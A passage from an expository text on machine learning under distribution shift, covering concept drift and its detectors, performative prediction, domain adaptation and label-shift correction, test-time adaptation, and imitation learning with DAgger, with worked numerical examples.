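The pattern of a change affects what a developer can do about it. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) distinguishes four patterns. In sudden drift, a new relation replaces the old one at a single moment, as when the COVID-19 pandemic changed what people bought. In gradual drift, a growing share of cases follows the new relation while the rest still follow the old one. In incremental drift, a single relation changes in many small steps, with no clear boundary between old and new. In recurring drift, an old relation returns, as holiday spending habits do every winter.

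Much of this literature also separates "real drift", a change in p(y | x), from "virtual drift", a change in p(x) alone, which is covariate shift over time. For a weather model trained on autumn data, the change to winter data is virtual drift if the same measurements still imply the same weather. As with any covariate shift, the harm depends on whether the model can represent the true relation.

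Real and virtual drift are hard to tell apart in practice. In credit card fraud, Khan and Sadaoui class customers' holiday spending as real drift and fraudsters' new tactics as virtual drift. Both would normally change p(y | x), which would make both real drift by their own definitions. For example, a large late-night purchase becomes weaker evidence of fraud when honest customers make more of them, and stronger evidence when fraudsters do.

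### Why old data can hurt

Suppose that the true mean of some quantity rises by d at every step, and that each observation adds noise with standard deviation s. A forecaster estimates the current mean by averaging the last n observations. Averaging leaves noise with variance s²/n. But the observations are about n/2 steps old on average, so the estimate lags the current mean by about dn/2. The expected squared error is therefore about

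s²/n + d²n²/4.

As the window gets longer, the first term falls and the second rises. The derivative, −s²/n² + d²n/2, is zero when n³ = 2s²/d². For s = 1 and d = 0.01, the best window is about 27 observations.

| Observations in the window | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.201 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.103 |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.260 |
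| 1,000 | 0.001 | 25.000 | 25.001 |

With 1,000 observations, the noise has almost disappeared, but the estimate is 5 units behind. A longer window shrinks the sampling gap but widens the distribution gap.

The harm comes from the age of the data rather than its amount. If the forecaster could take observations eight times as often, the drift per observation would be an eighth as large. The best window would then hold four times as many observations, and the lowest achievable error would fall to a quarter of its current value.

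### When more data from one period raises the error

Data can also do harm when they all come from a single period and the relation changes afterwards. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, worked out exactly when this happens for ridge regression. In this method the model predicts b·x, a weighted sum of the input features, and training picks the coefficients b that minimise

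average squared error + λ‖b‖²,

where ‖b‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Labels in the training data follow y = β·x plus noise. At test time they follow y = β′·x plus noise, with different coefficients β′. The inputs have the same distribution throughout, so the only change is concept shift.

The two extremes explain most of the result. Take features that are independent and have variance 1, and measure error as the squared distance between the prediction and the mean label at test time. With no data, the penalty keeps every coefficient at zero, and the error is ‖β′‖². With unlimited data, the model learns β exactly, and the error is

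‖β − β′‖² = ‖β‖² − 2β·β′ + ‖β′‖².

Unlimited training data therefore gives a lower test error than no data only if β·β′ is more than half of ‖β‖². Nguyen and colleagues showed that, in the limit of many features and many examples, the error moves steadily from its no-data value to its unlimited-data value as training data increases. If β·β′ is below the threshold, every increase in training data makes the model worse on the test population. The amount of label noise affects how fast the error changes but not the threshold.

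One version of the model has robust features, whose coefficients stay the same, and nonrobust features, whose coefficients drop to zero at test time. If all features start out equally important, more data help when more than half of them are robust. With ‖β‖² set to 1 and 80 per cent of the features robust, the error falls from 0.8 with no data to 0.2 with unlimited data. With 30 per cent robust, it rises from 0.3 to 0.7, because the trained model relies on features that no longer affect the outcome.

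The result assumes that the developer tunes λ for the training population, as ordinary cross-validation does. This tuning rules out double descent as an explanation. It also means that performance on validation data from the training period would improve steadily. A developer with labelled data from the test period could instead raise λ until the model predicted zero, and so do no worse than with no data.

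Test error can also change direction as training data grows if features differ in variance, since a model needs more data to learn the effects of low-variance features. Suppose high-variance and low-variance features each carry half of the signal, and the low-variance half becomes useless at test time. The error is then the same with no data as with unlimited data, but lower in between, because a model trained on a moderate sample learns mostly from the half that remains useful. If the high-variance half becomes useless instead, the error rises and then falls. In either case, a developer who doubled a small data set could draw the wrong conclusion about whether more data would help.

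Nguyen and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. They trained them to infer a linear relation from worked examples in the input. When the final question followed a relation different enough from the one in the examples, more examples made the answers worse, by about as much as the theory predicted.

They also trained simple classifiers on up to 60,000 images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing). They broke the test images down into principal components, which are patterns of pixels ordered by how much they vary. They then shuffled the low-variance components between test images, which preserved the components' overall distribution but removed their information about the label. When few components were left intact, classifiers with more training data were less accurate.

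The image experiments are stronger evidence for the general pattern than for the exact threshold. The shuffling is artificial and can produce combinations of components that no real image has, so the inputs change along with their relation to the labels. The theory covers one abrupt change in a linear model, and the paper proposes no remedy.

### Detecting drift from errors

A developer who cannot predict when a relation will change can monitor the model's errors. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, tracks the error rate as a factory control chart tracks a measurement. After i labelled cases, let p be the share that the model got wrong, and let s = √(p(1 − p)/i) be the standard deviation of that share. DDM stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest. It gives a warning when the current p + s reaches the stored p plus two stored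 standard deviations, and it signals drift when the current p + s reaches the stored p plus three.

Suppose the lowest point comes after 1,000 cases with p = 0.10. Then s is about 0.0095, the warning level is 0.119 and the drift level is 0.128. After a drift signal, the developer trains a new model on the cases that have arrived since the warning.

Because p averages over the whole history, DDM detects drift more slowly after a long stable period. If the true error rate jumps from 10 to 20 per cent after 1,000 cases, p + s takes about 240 more cases to reach the drift level. After 10,000 stable cases it takes about 640, even though the drift level is lower, at 0.109. A later version, RDDM, discards old cases and, according to Khan and Sadaoui, usually detects drift earlier.

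ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, addresses the window-length problem more directly. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published it in 2007. It keeps a window of recent errors and tries different ways of cutting the window into an older and a newer part. If the average error rates of the two parts differ by more than

√(ln(4n/δ) / 2m),

ADWIN signals drift and drops the older part of its window. The length of the whole window is n, m is the product of the two parts' lengths divided by their sum, and δ limits the chance of a false alarm. The window grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change, so users don't need to know the speed of the drift in advance.

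With 10,000 stable cases in the window and δ = 0.002, a 30-point jump in the error rate crosses this threshold after about 95 cases, and a 10-point jump after about 920. (Software versions often use a tighter threshold that accounts for the variance of the errors.) A larger δ would shorten the delay but produce more false alarms. This trade-off applies to every detector, and an extreme setting can make a detector useless. In one of the benchmarks described below, the GMA method caught 97 to 100 per cent of the changes, but only 5 to 8 per cent of its alarms were correct.

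### Why labels matter

When DDM and ADWIN monitor errors, they need the true label of each case soon after the prediction. A bank that makes five-year loans may wait years to learn which borrowers repaid. Monitoring the inputs instead is appealing because they are available immediately.

As the example of swapped cat and dog labels showed, a method that monitors only the inputs cannot detect a change in p(y | x) if p(x) stays the same. Its chance of flagging such a drift equals its false-alarm rate. Adding a fixed model's predictions does not help, because the model computes them from the same inputs. Monitoring the inputs makes sense only if there is reason to assume some link between them and p(y | x), such as that the two change together.

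### The 2026 benchmarks

Researchers have proposed dozens of detectors, but it has been hard to tell which work. Real streams rarely come with a record of when drift happened, so most comparisons used artificial streams with simple changes at known times. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, list further problems. Common measures, such as the average time between false alarms, depend on the length of the stream. Many studies tuned a detector on the same stream they used to evaluate it, which is adaptive overfitting again. Other studies checked whether retraining after each alarm improved accuracy, but this confuses the detector's quality with the model's ability to adapt.

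Their benchmark adds known changes to real data. They took seven real data sets of 8,563 to 100,000 cases and shuffled each one to remove any drift it already contained. At a random point between 50 and 80 per cent of the way through, they made one of four changes:

- They dropped some of the cases from one class.
- They relabelled one class as another.
- They rearranged the input columns.
- They removed all cases in which a chosen input was above its median.

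Each change had an abrupt and a gradual version, with 50 trials per data set. The model was a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as cases arrive. An alarm counted as correct if it came between the start of the drift and a cutoff 500 to 2,500 cases after the drift ended, depending on the data set. Cerqueira and colleagues chose each detector's settings on six of the data sets and tested it on the seventh. Their main measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of changes detected). They also measured detection delay and the false alarm rate.

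They report results for 14 detectors. These are the F1 scores of six of them on abrupt changes:

| Detector | Inputs removed | Columns rearranged | Class made rarer | Class relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| ABCD | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ADWIN | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| DDM | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| ABCD(X) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

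SEED and STEPD, which both compare recent errors with earlier ones, did best overall. Cerqueira and colleagues also count ABCD among the consistently best methods, but its average rank was only about eighth on two of the four abrupt changes. Even the best scores were low, and only 23 per cent of SEED's alarms were correct when the relabelling was gradual.

ABCD(X) is the version of ABCD that monitors inputs instead of errors. It was nearly perfect at detecting rearranged columns but useless at detecting relabelled classes, as expected, because relabelling doesn't change the inputs. It also missed almost all of the other two changes, even though one of them, removing every case with a high value of some input, changes the inputs a good deal. The lack of an alarm from an input monitor is therefore weak evidence that even the inputs are stable.

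The benchmark makes the task easier than it usually is, because the true label arrives immediately after each prediction and each run contains only one change. Shuffling also removes natural patterns over time, such as seasons, that might cause false alarms in practice. The benchmark does not include incremental or recurring drift.

In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) focus on a different weakness, the influence of the model whose errors the detector monitors. On one artificial stream, they scored detectors by dividing the time between false alarms by the detection delay, then multiplying by the share of drifts detected. DDM came first of three detectors with a naive Bayes classifier, scoring 29.6 against 14.2 for CUSUM and 10.4 for ADWIN, but last with a Hoeffding tree, scoring 1.1 against 40.4 for CUSUM and 8.8 for ADWIN.

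To reduce this influence, their main test used one simple, reproducible classifier in nine configurations, with ten detectors and 16 data sets. They counted repeated alarms about the same drift separately from false alarms, which earlier studies often had not. Their overall score multiplies the share of drifts caught, the share of alarms that were not false, and one minus the delay as a fraction of the time allowed. A detector that catches 80 per cent of drifts, with a quarter of its alarms false and an average delay of 40 per cent of the time allowed, scores 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.36.

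No detector was best on every component. ADWIN detected the largest share of drifts but was prone to false alarms. DDM and Page-Hinkley, an older method, raised fewer false alarms but reacted slowly.

The two benchmarks rank some detectors differently. Page-Hinkley was competitive in the overall score of Iovine and colleagues, who left every detector at its default settings, but was among the worst in the other benchmark even after tuning. Cerqueira and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their claim that the choice of classifier leaves the ranking largely unchanged. When they tested five classifiers on electricity prices with relabelled classes, four different detectors came first or tied for first, and Page-Hinkley's F1 score ranged from 0.00 to 0.78. A developer choosing a detector would do better to test a few on her own model, with artificial changes added to her own data, than to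 rely on a published ranking.

### Adapting, and what it costs

The simplest response to drift is to train on a sliding window of recent cases. The developer has to store the window and choose its length, and a window that suits slow drift is too long just after a sudden change.

Forgetting gives old cases less and less weight instead of cutting them off. In the drifting-mean example, the forecaster could update her estimate by moving it a fraction a of the way towards each new observation. The error is then about s²a/2 + d²/a², which is lowest at a³ = 4d²/s², or a ≈ 0.074. The minimum error is about 0.055, the same as for the best window, but this method stores only one number. It still requires a guess about how fast the mean drifts.

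Retraining on a schedule needs no detector, but it wastes money when nothing has changed and reacts late when a change comes just after a retraining. Suppose a model is exactly right when retrained, its squared error after t steps is d²t², where d is the rate of drift, and each retraining costs the equivalent of C units of squared error. With T steps between retrainings, the average cost per step is C/T + d²T²/3, which is lowest when T³ = 3C/(2d²). If retraining becomes a thousand times as expensive, the best interval between retrainings is therefore ten times as long.

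Retraining after an alarm avoids needless work if the detector is good, but each false alarm can throw away useful data. The damage can be large. Khan and Sadaoui tested detectors on five days of network traffic from July 2017, where the model had to separate attacks from normal activity. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random attack above a random normal case, so guessing scores 0.5. A naive Bayes classifier scored 0.80 when any of nine detectors controlled its retraining, but with either of two others, FTDD and KSWIN, it scored 0.38, worse than guessing. On electricity prices, the same two detectors lowered its score only from 0.75 to 0.70.

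Nobody knows when the relation changed in this traffic, so the results cannot show whether the two detectors missed real drift or raised false alarms. False alarms would have been harmful, because the tests used a window of only 50 cases, which left a retrained model little to learn from.

Ensembles avoid starting from scratch by keeping several models and giving more weight to those that do well on current data. *Incremental Learning in Nonstationary Environments with Controlled Forgetting* (Elwell and Polikar, 2009) describes Learn++.NSE, an algorithm that adds a classifier for each new batch of data. It weights every classifier by its accuracy on current and past batches, adjusted for age. This suits recurring drift, because a model from last winter can regain influence when winter returns.

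In Khan and Sadaoui's tests on artificial streams with abrupt drift, an ensemble called the adaptive random forest had an average AUC of 0.94, while single Hoeffding trees with detectors averaged 0.58 to 0.69. The short window probably exaggerates the difference, since the single models had to rebuild from recent cases while the ensembles could keep up to 15 models. Ensembles also need more memory and computing time, and they can perform poorly. On the network traffic, two ensembles of naive Bayes classifiers scored 0.36 and 0.37.

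### When the model changes the data

Sometimes the model itself causes the drift, though all of these responses treat it as coming from outside. When a navigation app predicts a long delay on a road, it sends drivers elsewhere, and the delay shrinks. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues named this effect in their 2020 paper *Performative Prediction*, and asked whether repeatedly retraining on the latest data will ever produce a model that no longer needs retraining.

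Suppose that the average journey on a road takes 30 − 0.5θ minutes when the app predicts θ minutes. If the app starts by predicting 30, the average journey takes 15 minutes. After retraining, the app predicts 15, and the average rises to 22.5. With further retraining, the average goes to 18.75, then 20.6, and eventually settles at 20, where the prediction is correct on average. If drivers respond more strongly, so that the average is 30 − 1.2θ, the predictions do not settle. Starting from 15, they go to 12, 15.6, 11.3 and 16.5, and each swing is larger than the last.

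Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition that involves three quantities. The first, ε, is the largest distance that the data distribution moves for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The second, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. The third, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters, so a large γ means that the data pin down the best model firmly. Repeated retraining on full knowledge of the current distribution converges to a single stable model if

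ε < γ/β.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1 under this condition. For squared loss in the road example, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. The first group of drivers (ε = 0.5) meets it, but the second (ε = 1.2) does not.

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but a different model might have a lower error on the data that it would produce. When the response is too strong for the condition to hold, there can be several stable models. Suppose that a lender sets interest rates from predicted risk. If it predicts that half of its borrowers will default, it charges so much that half of them do. If it predicts that 10 per cent will default, it charges less and 10 per cent do. Both predictions match the resulting default rate, but the expected squared error is 0.25 in the first case and 0.09 in the second.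 A lender that starts with the first model and retrains on its own data will never reach the second.

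## Adapting to a new population without labels

Inputs are usually much cheaper to collect than labels. A hospital that buys an X-ray classifier trained elsewhere already has thousands of its own scans, but it would have to pay radiologists to label them. The developer has labelled examples from P but only unlabelled inputs from Q. Researchers call this problem unsupervised domain adaptation. Importance weighting is one method, but it requires covariate shift and training examples wherever Q has cases. Other methods rely on different assumptions about the labels in Q, and unlabelled inputs can never fully confirm those assumptions.

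### What limits the error on Q

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that guided much of the later work. Suppose that there are two labels and that the developer will choose a model h from some class of models. Then

error of h on Q ≤ error of h on P + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

The distance d depends only on the inputs, and only on differences that can affect the predictions of models in the class. Any two of these models disagree at some rate on inputs from P and at some rate on inputs from Q. The largest difference between the two rates, over all pairs of models, is ½ d. This value never exceeds the total variation distance and can be much smaller. If no model in the class can use the brand of tube that held a blood sample, a change of brand adds nothing to d.

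The joint error λ is the lowest sum of error on P and error on Q that any single model in the class can achieve. Call that model h*. The proof compares h with h* in three steps:

- The error of h on Q is at most the error of h* on Q plus the rate at which h and h* disagree there.
- They disagree on Q at most ½ d more often than on P.
- On P they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their errors on P.

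Adding these up gives the bound.

A developer can estimate the error on P from held-out examples. She can approximate d with a classifier that predicts whether an input came from P or Q, like the one used for importance weights. If the classifier's error rate is e, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 for guessing and 2 for perfect separation. But λ includes an error on Q, so estimating it requires labels from Q.

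The same group's earlier paper, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), assumes that λ is small. For a spam filter moved to a new user's inbox, this means assuming that people mostly agree about what counts as spam. The paper acknowledges that ordinary learning needs no such assumption, because a large training set will show if no model in the class fits the problem. In domain adaptation, some models may fit P perfectly but all fail on Q, and nothing in the training data reveals this. Ben-David and colleagues believed that such cases would not arise in realistic problems with a rich enough class of models.

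They tested the idea on software that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, trained on financial news and applied to biomedical abstracts. They compared three ways of representing each word:

| Representation | Training loss | Estimated d | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

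The random projection mixed the original features, which hid the difference between the two kinds of text but also the grammar. Structural correspondence learning describes a feature by how often it occurs alongside features common to both kinds of text, and it kept both quantities low. The bound is loose. With the original features, half of d is already about 0.9, so the bound allows almost any error, while the actual error was 25 per cent.

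### Training an encoder to hide the source

Developers cannot measure λ, so the natural strategy is to reduce the other two terms. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) does this with a network in three parts. An encoder turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation. A label predictor learns from the labelled examples in P to predict a label from the representation. A domain classifier uses the same representation to predict whether the input came from P or Q, which requires no class labels.

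Training adjusts the label predictor and the domain classifier to reduce their own losses. It adjusts the encoder to reduce the label loss but increase the domain classifier's loss. In each step the encoder's parameters move in the direction

−(gradient of label loss) + k × (gradient of domain loss),

where a gradient is the direction of steepest increase and k sets the strength of the second goal. Ganin and Victor Lempitsky had introduced a simple device for this, the gradient reversal layer, in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). It sits between the encoder and the domain classifier. It passes representations forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −k on the way back. When training succeeds, the domain classifier does little better than chance, so the estimated distance between the two sets of representations is small.

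Adversarial training worked well on some image tasks. A network trained on plain handwritten digits correctly classified 52 per cent of digits placed over patches of colour photographs, and adversarial training raised this to 77 per cent. Training on labelled examples of the new images gave 96 per cent. But adversarial training did not improve on an accuracy of about 25 per cent when a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographed house numbers. In telling good reviews from bad across twelve pairs of Amazon product categories, average accuracy rose only from 76.1 to 76.3 per cent.

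### Matching inputs with opposite labels

Low error on P and a perfect match between representations do not guarantee low error on Q. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which each input is a single number:

- Under P, x is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 when x is above −0.5.
- Under Q, x is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 when x is below 1.5.

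A model that answers 1 between −0.5 and 1.5, and 0 elsewhere, is always right, so λ is zero.

Now suppose the encoder adds 1 to every input from P and subtracts 1 from every input from Q. Both sets of representations are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can tell them apart. But inputs from P and Q that share a representation now have opposite labels. For example, −0.25 and 1.75 both become 0.75, although the first has label 1 and the second has label 0. Any prediction at 0.75 is therefore right for one population and wrong for the other. The same is true of every other representation, so the error rates on P and Q add up to 100 per cent, and a model with no errors on P is wrong about every case in Q.

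The bound still holds because the encoder has raised λ from 0 to 1, but the training objective does not reflect this change. An encoder that adds 1 to inputs from P but replaces each x from Q with 2 − x would match the populations equally well and score the same on everything training measures, yet it would allow a single model to be right about both populations.

The failure cannot occur if the label has the same relation to the *representation* in P and Q. Assuming covariate shift in the original inputs is not enough, since the failure occurs here even though one rule labels every input correctly. Zhao and colleagues prove another bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the two labelling rules. If the rules agree on the representation, matching the representations and reducing the error on P is enough. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019)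 similarly concludes that adaptation between non-overlapping populations is impossible without further assumptions about unobservable quantities.

A check that uses no labels from Q can miss the failure too. Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation to choose settings such as k in some of their experiments. They trained a model on P, used it to label inputs from Q, trained a second model on those labels, and tested the second model on P. In the example, the first model gets every label in Q wrong. If the second training run finds the same matching, the second model reverses the mistake and scores perfectly on P. Even a few dozen real labels from Q would expose the problem.

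Matching also fails when the classes differ in frequency between the populations. If the representations have identical distributions, the model must predict each class at the same rate in both populations. If 20 per cent of people in P are ill and 50 per cent in Q, the model's error rates in the two populations must therefore add up to at least 30 per cent. For example, a model that labels 20 per cent of people as ill in both must misclassify at least 30 per cent of Q. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound that also covers imperfect matching.

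They then ran domain-adversarial training on four pairs of digit collections with different class frequencies. Accuracy on the new collection peaked within 10 iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the training collection kept rising. This is overfitting caused by mismatch, but domain-adversarial matching may not be the only cause of the decline. Ganin and colleagues had seen a slight decline of the same kind on photographs of office objects, and the decline became much worse when they switched off the domain classifier.

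*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) therefore proposes matching representations within each class instead of overall. The class frequencies can then differ between the two populations, but the developer has to estimate them for Q.

### Correcting for new class frequencies

Under label shift, a developer can estimate those frequencies without any labels from Q. Suppose that a classifier flags 80 per cent of ill people and 10 per cent of healthy people in held-out data from P. These rates depend only on what ill and healthy people look like, so under label shift they are the same in Q. If a share q of the new population is ill, the classifier should flag a share

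0.80q + 0.10(1 − q).

If it actually flags 45 per cent of new cases, then

q = (0.45 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.5.

Half of the new population is ill. The classifier's mistakes do not distort this estimate, because the developer knows how often each kind occurs and can correct for them.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extended this calculation to any number of classes, with one equation for each class the model can predict. The method needs some training examples of every class that occurs in Q, and a classifier whose predictions differ enough between classes for the equations to have only one solution. Epidemiologists had already used the same idea for screening tests in 1966. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a second family of methods, which use the classifier's probabilities to find the class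 frequencies that make the new inputs most likely.

A poor classifier makes the estimate noisy. With 1,000 new cases, the standard error of the flagged share is about 1.6 percentage points. Dividing by 0.70 gives a standard error of about 2 points for q. A classifier that flags 50 per cent of ill people and 40 per cent of healthy ones would also flag 45 per cent of this population, but the divisor would be 0.10, so the standard error for q would be about 16 points.

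Once the developer knows q, she can correct the predictions. If 10 per cent of people in P were ill, the odds of illness have gone from 1:9 to 1:1, so she multiplies the odds in every prediction by 9. A person to whom the model gave a 30 per cent chance of illness now has a 79 per cent chance, if the original probabilities were accurate. Lipton and colleagues instead retrained the model with class weights, but researchers later found that the effect of such weights fades in deep networks.

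Their tests on images of digits and objects showed better accuracy than an uncorrected classifier, but they created the shift by resampling the classes, which guaranteed that the assumption held. In practice it can fail. Suppose that 10 per cent of people are still ill, but a harmless cold makes the classifier flag 20 per cent of healthy people instead of 10. It then flags 26 per cent of everyone, and the formula gives an estimate of 23 per cent ill. As a partial check, Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the training inputs by the estimated class frequencies and seeing whether they then resemble the new inputs. Label shift is most plausible when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms.

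### Models that keep adapting in use

Test-time adaptation continues to adjust the model after deployment. In the strictest version, the system has only the trained model and a stream of unlabelled inputs, and it must make predictions for each batch before the next arrives. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) note in *Tempora* that researchers mostly test it on covariate shift caused by corrupted images. Such corruption lowers one standard network's accuracy from 76.1 per cent on ordinary ImageNet photographs to 18 per cent.

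A widely used method, TENT, makes two changes. It recomputes the averages and variances that batch normalisation uses to rescale signals, taking them from the current batch instead of the training data. It also adjusts a small set of scaling parameters to reduce the entropy of the predictions,

−Σ p ln p,

summed over classes and averaged over the batch. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class. For two classes it is 0.33 at 90/10 and 0.69 at 50/50, so reducing it makes predictions more confident.

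Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, separated the effects of the two changes in a small study. They applied 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity to 10,000 small photographs in ten classes. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, at three of the levels:

| Severity | No adaptation | New averages and variances only | TENT |
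|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9 | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 87.6 |
| 5 | 56.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 |

Over all 75 conditions, TENT raised accuracy by 13.3 points, but using the new averages and variances alone raised it by 12.2, so reducing entropy added only about one point. But each method lowered accuracy in six or seven conditions, mostly mild changes of brightness, fog or contrast where the original model was already at least 90 per cent accurate.

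Entropy is an imperfect proxy for accuracy, because a model that assigns every image to the same class with complete confidence has zero entropy. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) reports results close to this failure. TENT averaged 24 per cent accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs, and only 1.5 per cent on foggy ones. The foggy images were still recognisable, since EATA, a related method that skips unreliable inputs and limits how far the parameters move, scored 46 per cent on them.

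Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse in a stream of 256 batches, but this is weak evidence that a model would remain stable in a long deployment. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that the standard benchmarks are unsuitable for testing stability over long runs, in which models are highly prone to collapse. It proposes resetting parts of the model to their original state. *The Batch Size Can Be One* uses a warning signal to decide when to reset. It periodically reclassifies a stored bank with one entry per class and records the largest share of entries that the model assigns to any single class. With 1,000 classes, this share is near 0.001 for a healthy model and 1 for a fully collapsed one.

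Adaptation also takes time, which most evaluations ignore. If a system can process only half of the incoming batches before their deadlines, it must be twice as accurate on those batches as the unadapted model to match that model's overall accuracy. Sreeram and colleagues compared nine methods in 240 timed evaluations on corrupted ImageNet images. The method that won most often without time limits lost 211 of the timed evaluations.

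## Training losses that differ from how the model is used

Entropy is a poor substitute for accuracy partly because it ignores the labels. Most classifiers instead train on cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. Cross-entropy still scores predictions differently from accuracy, and this objective gap can remain even when the training examples perfectly match the cases in use.

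### Cross-entropy in place of accuracy

Accuracy changes in jumps, so developers train on cross-entropy, which changes smoothly with the model's predicted probabilities. A model that minimises cross-entropy by giving the true probability of each label also achieves the best possible accuracy, if it always chooses the most likely label. But when two models are imperfect, the one with lower cross-entropy can also have lower accuracy.

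Suppose that three models each classify ten test cases, with two possible labels:

| Probability given to the right label | Cross-entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on all ten cases | 0.51 | 100% |
| 0.99 on nine cases, 0.4 on one | 0.10 | 90% |
| 0.99 on nine cases, 0.0001 on one | 0.93 | 90% |

The second model has a fifth of the first one's cross-entropy but makes a mistake that the first avoids. The third has the same accuracy as the second but nine times the cross-entropy, because the logarithm gives a very confident mistake a large loss. A network can move from the second row to the third during a long training run as it grows more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones, so its held-out cross-entropy rises while its accuracy stays the same.

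Unlimited data does not remove the disagreement if the model is too simple. Take a classifier with one parameter, w, which answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). Nine cases in ten have x = 1 and the right answer "yes". The rest have x = 10 and the right answer "no". Any positive w is right 90 per cent of the time and any negative w is right 10 per cent of the time. But the slope of the cross-entropy at w = 0 is

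−0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 10 × 1/2 = 0.05,

so the loss falls as w drops below zero, and it is lowest near w = −0.02. The rare cases win because their scores change ten times as fast as the common ones. If the model could also learn a threshold between 1 and 10, it would classify every case correctly and the conflict would disappear.

The usual remedy is to train on cross-entropy but use accuracy on the validation set to choose between models and decide when to stop training. This works when the validation inputs resemble those the model will receive in use. It can fail when the model's own outputs determine its later inputs.

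### When outputs become later inputs

In imitation learning, a developer records an expert at work and trains a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, to copy the expert's choices. For a driving program, the recording would include what a human driver saw and how she steered. The training loss measures mistakes only in states that the expert reached. When the policy drives, its own steering affects what it sees next, so it can reach states the expert never did. This is a distribution gap if each step is scored separately, because the same loss applies to different states. It is an objective gap if the whole run is scored, because the training loss ignores how each mistake affects later steps.

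A policy that picks the wrong action in 1 per cent of the expert's states would make one mistake per 100-step run on average if mistakes had no after-effects. If instead the first mistake leads to states that never appeared in training, and every action after that is wrong, the chance that the policy has gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.99^t. Adding this up over 100 steps gives about 37 mistakes on average. Over 10 steps the same policy would make about 0.5, so making the run ten times as long makes the number of mistakes about 70 times as large.

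Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that if the task loss at each step is between 0 and 1, any policy with error rate e on the expert's states has a total loss over T steps at most T²e higher than the expert's. In the example this is 100, which is also the highest possible loss for a 100-step run, so the bound guarantees nothing. In some problems, though, the extra loss does grow with the square of T. In one example from 2006, an error rate of 1 per cent leads to about 29 mistakes in 100 steps. This is below 37 because, in the formula, a second slip can undo the first.

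### Training on the learner's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record the expert's actions on some runs and train a policy to copy them.
2. Let the policy control some new runs and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of those states.
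4. Add these labelled states to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the policy that does best on validation runs.

If the car drifts towards the verge in step 2, the expert's answers in step 3 show how to steer back, which her own driving might never have demonstrated. A variant lets the expert take some actions in early runs, so a bad first policy does not fill the data with states a better one would never reach. The simple version, in which she controls only the first round, often did best in practice.

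Keeping the old data matters for the proof because training on all the data so far makes DAgger an online-learning method whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Each policy's loss is measured on the states that policy reached, so if the average is low, at least one policy must do well on its own states.

The cost of such a policy exceeds the expert's by at most about uTe, where e is the error rate on the learner's own states and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If getting the car back on the road would take the expert the equivalent of three bad steps, u is 3, and with e = 0.01 and T = 100 the extra cost is at most about 3. If one wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u is about 100 and the bound is no better than before.

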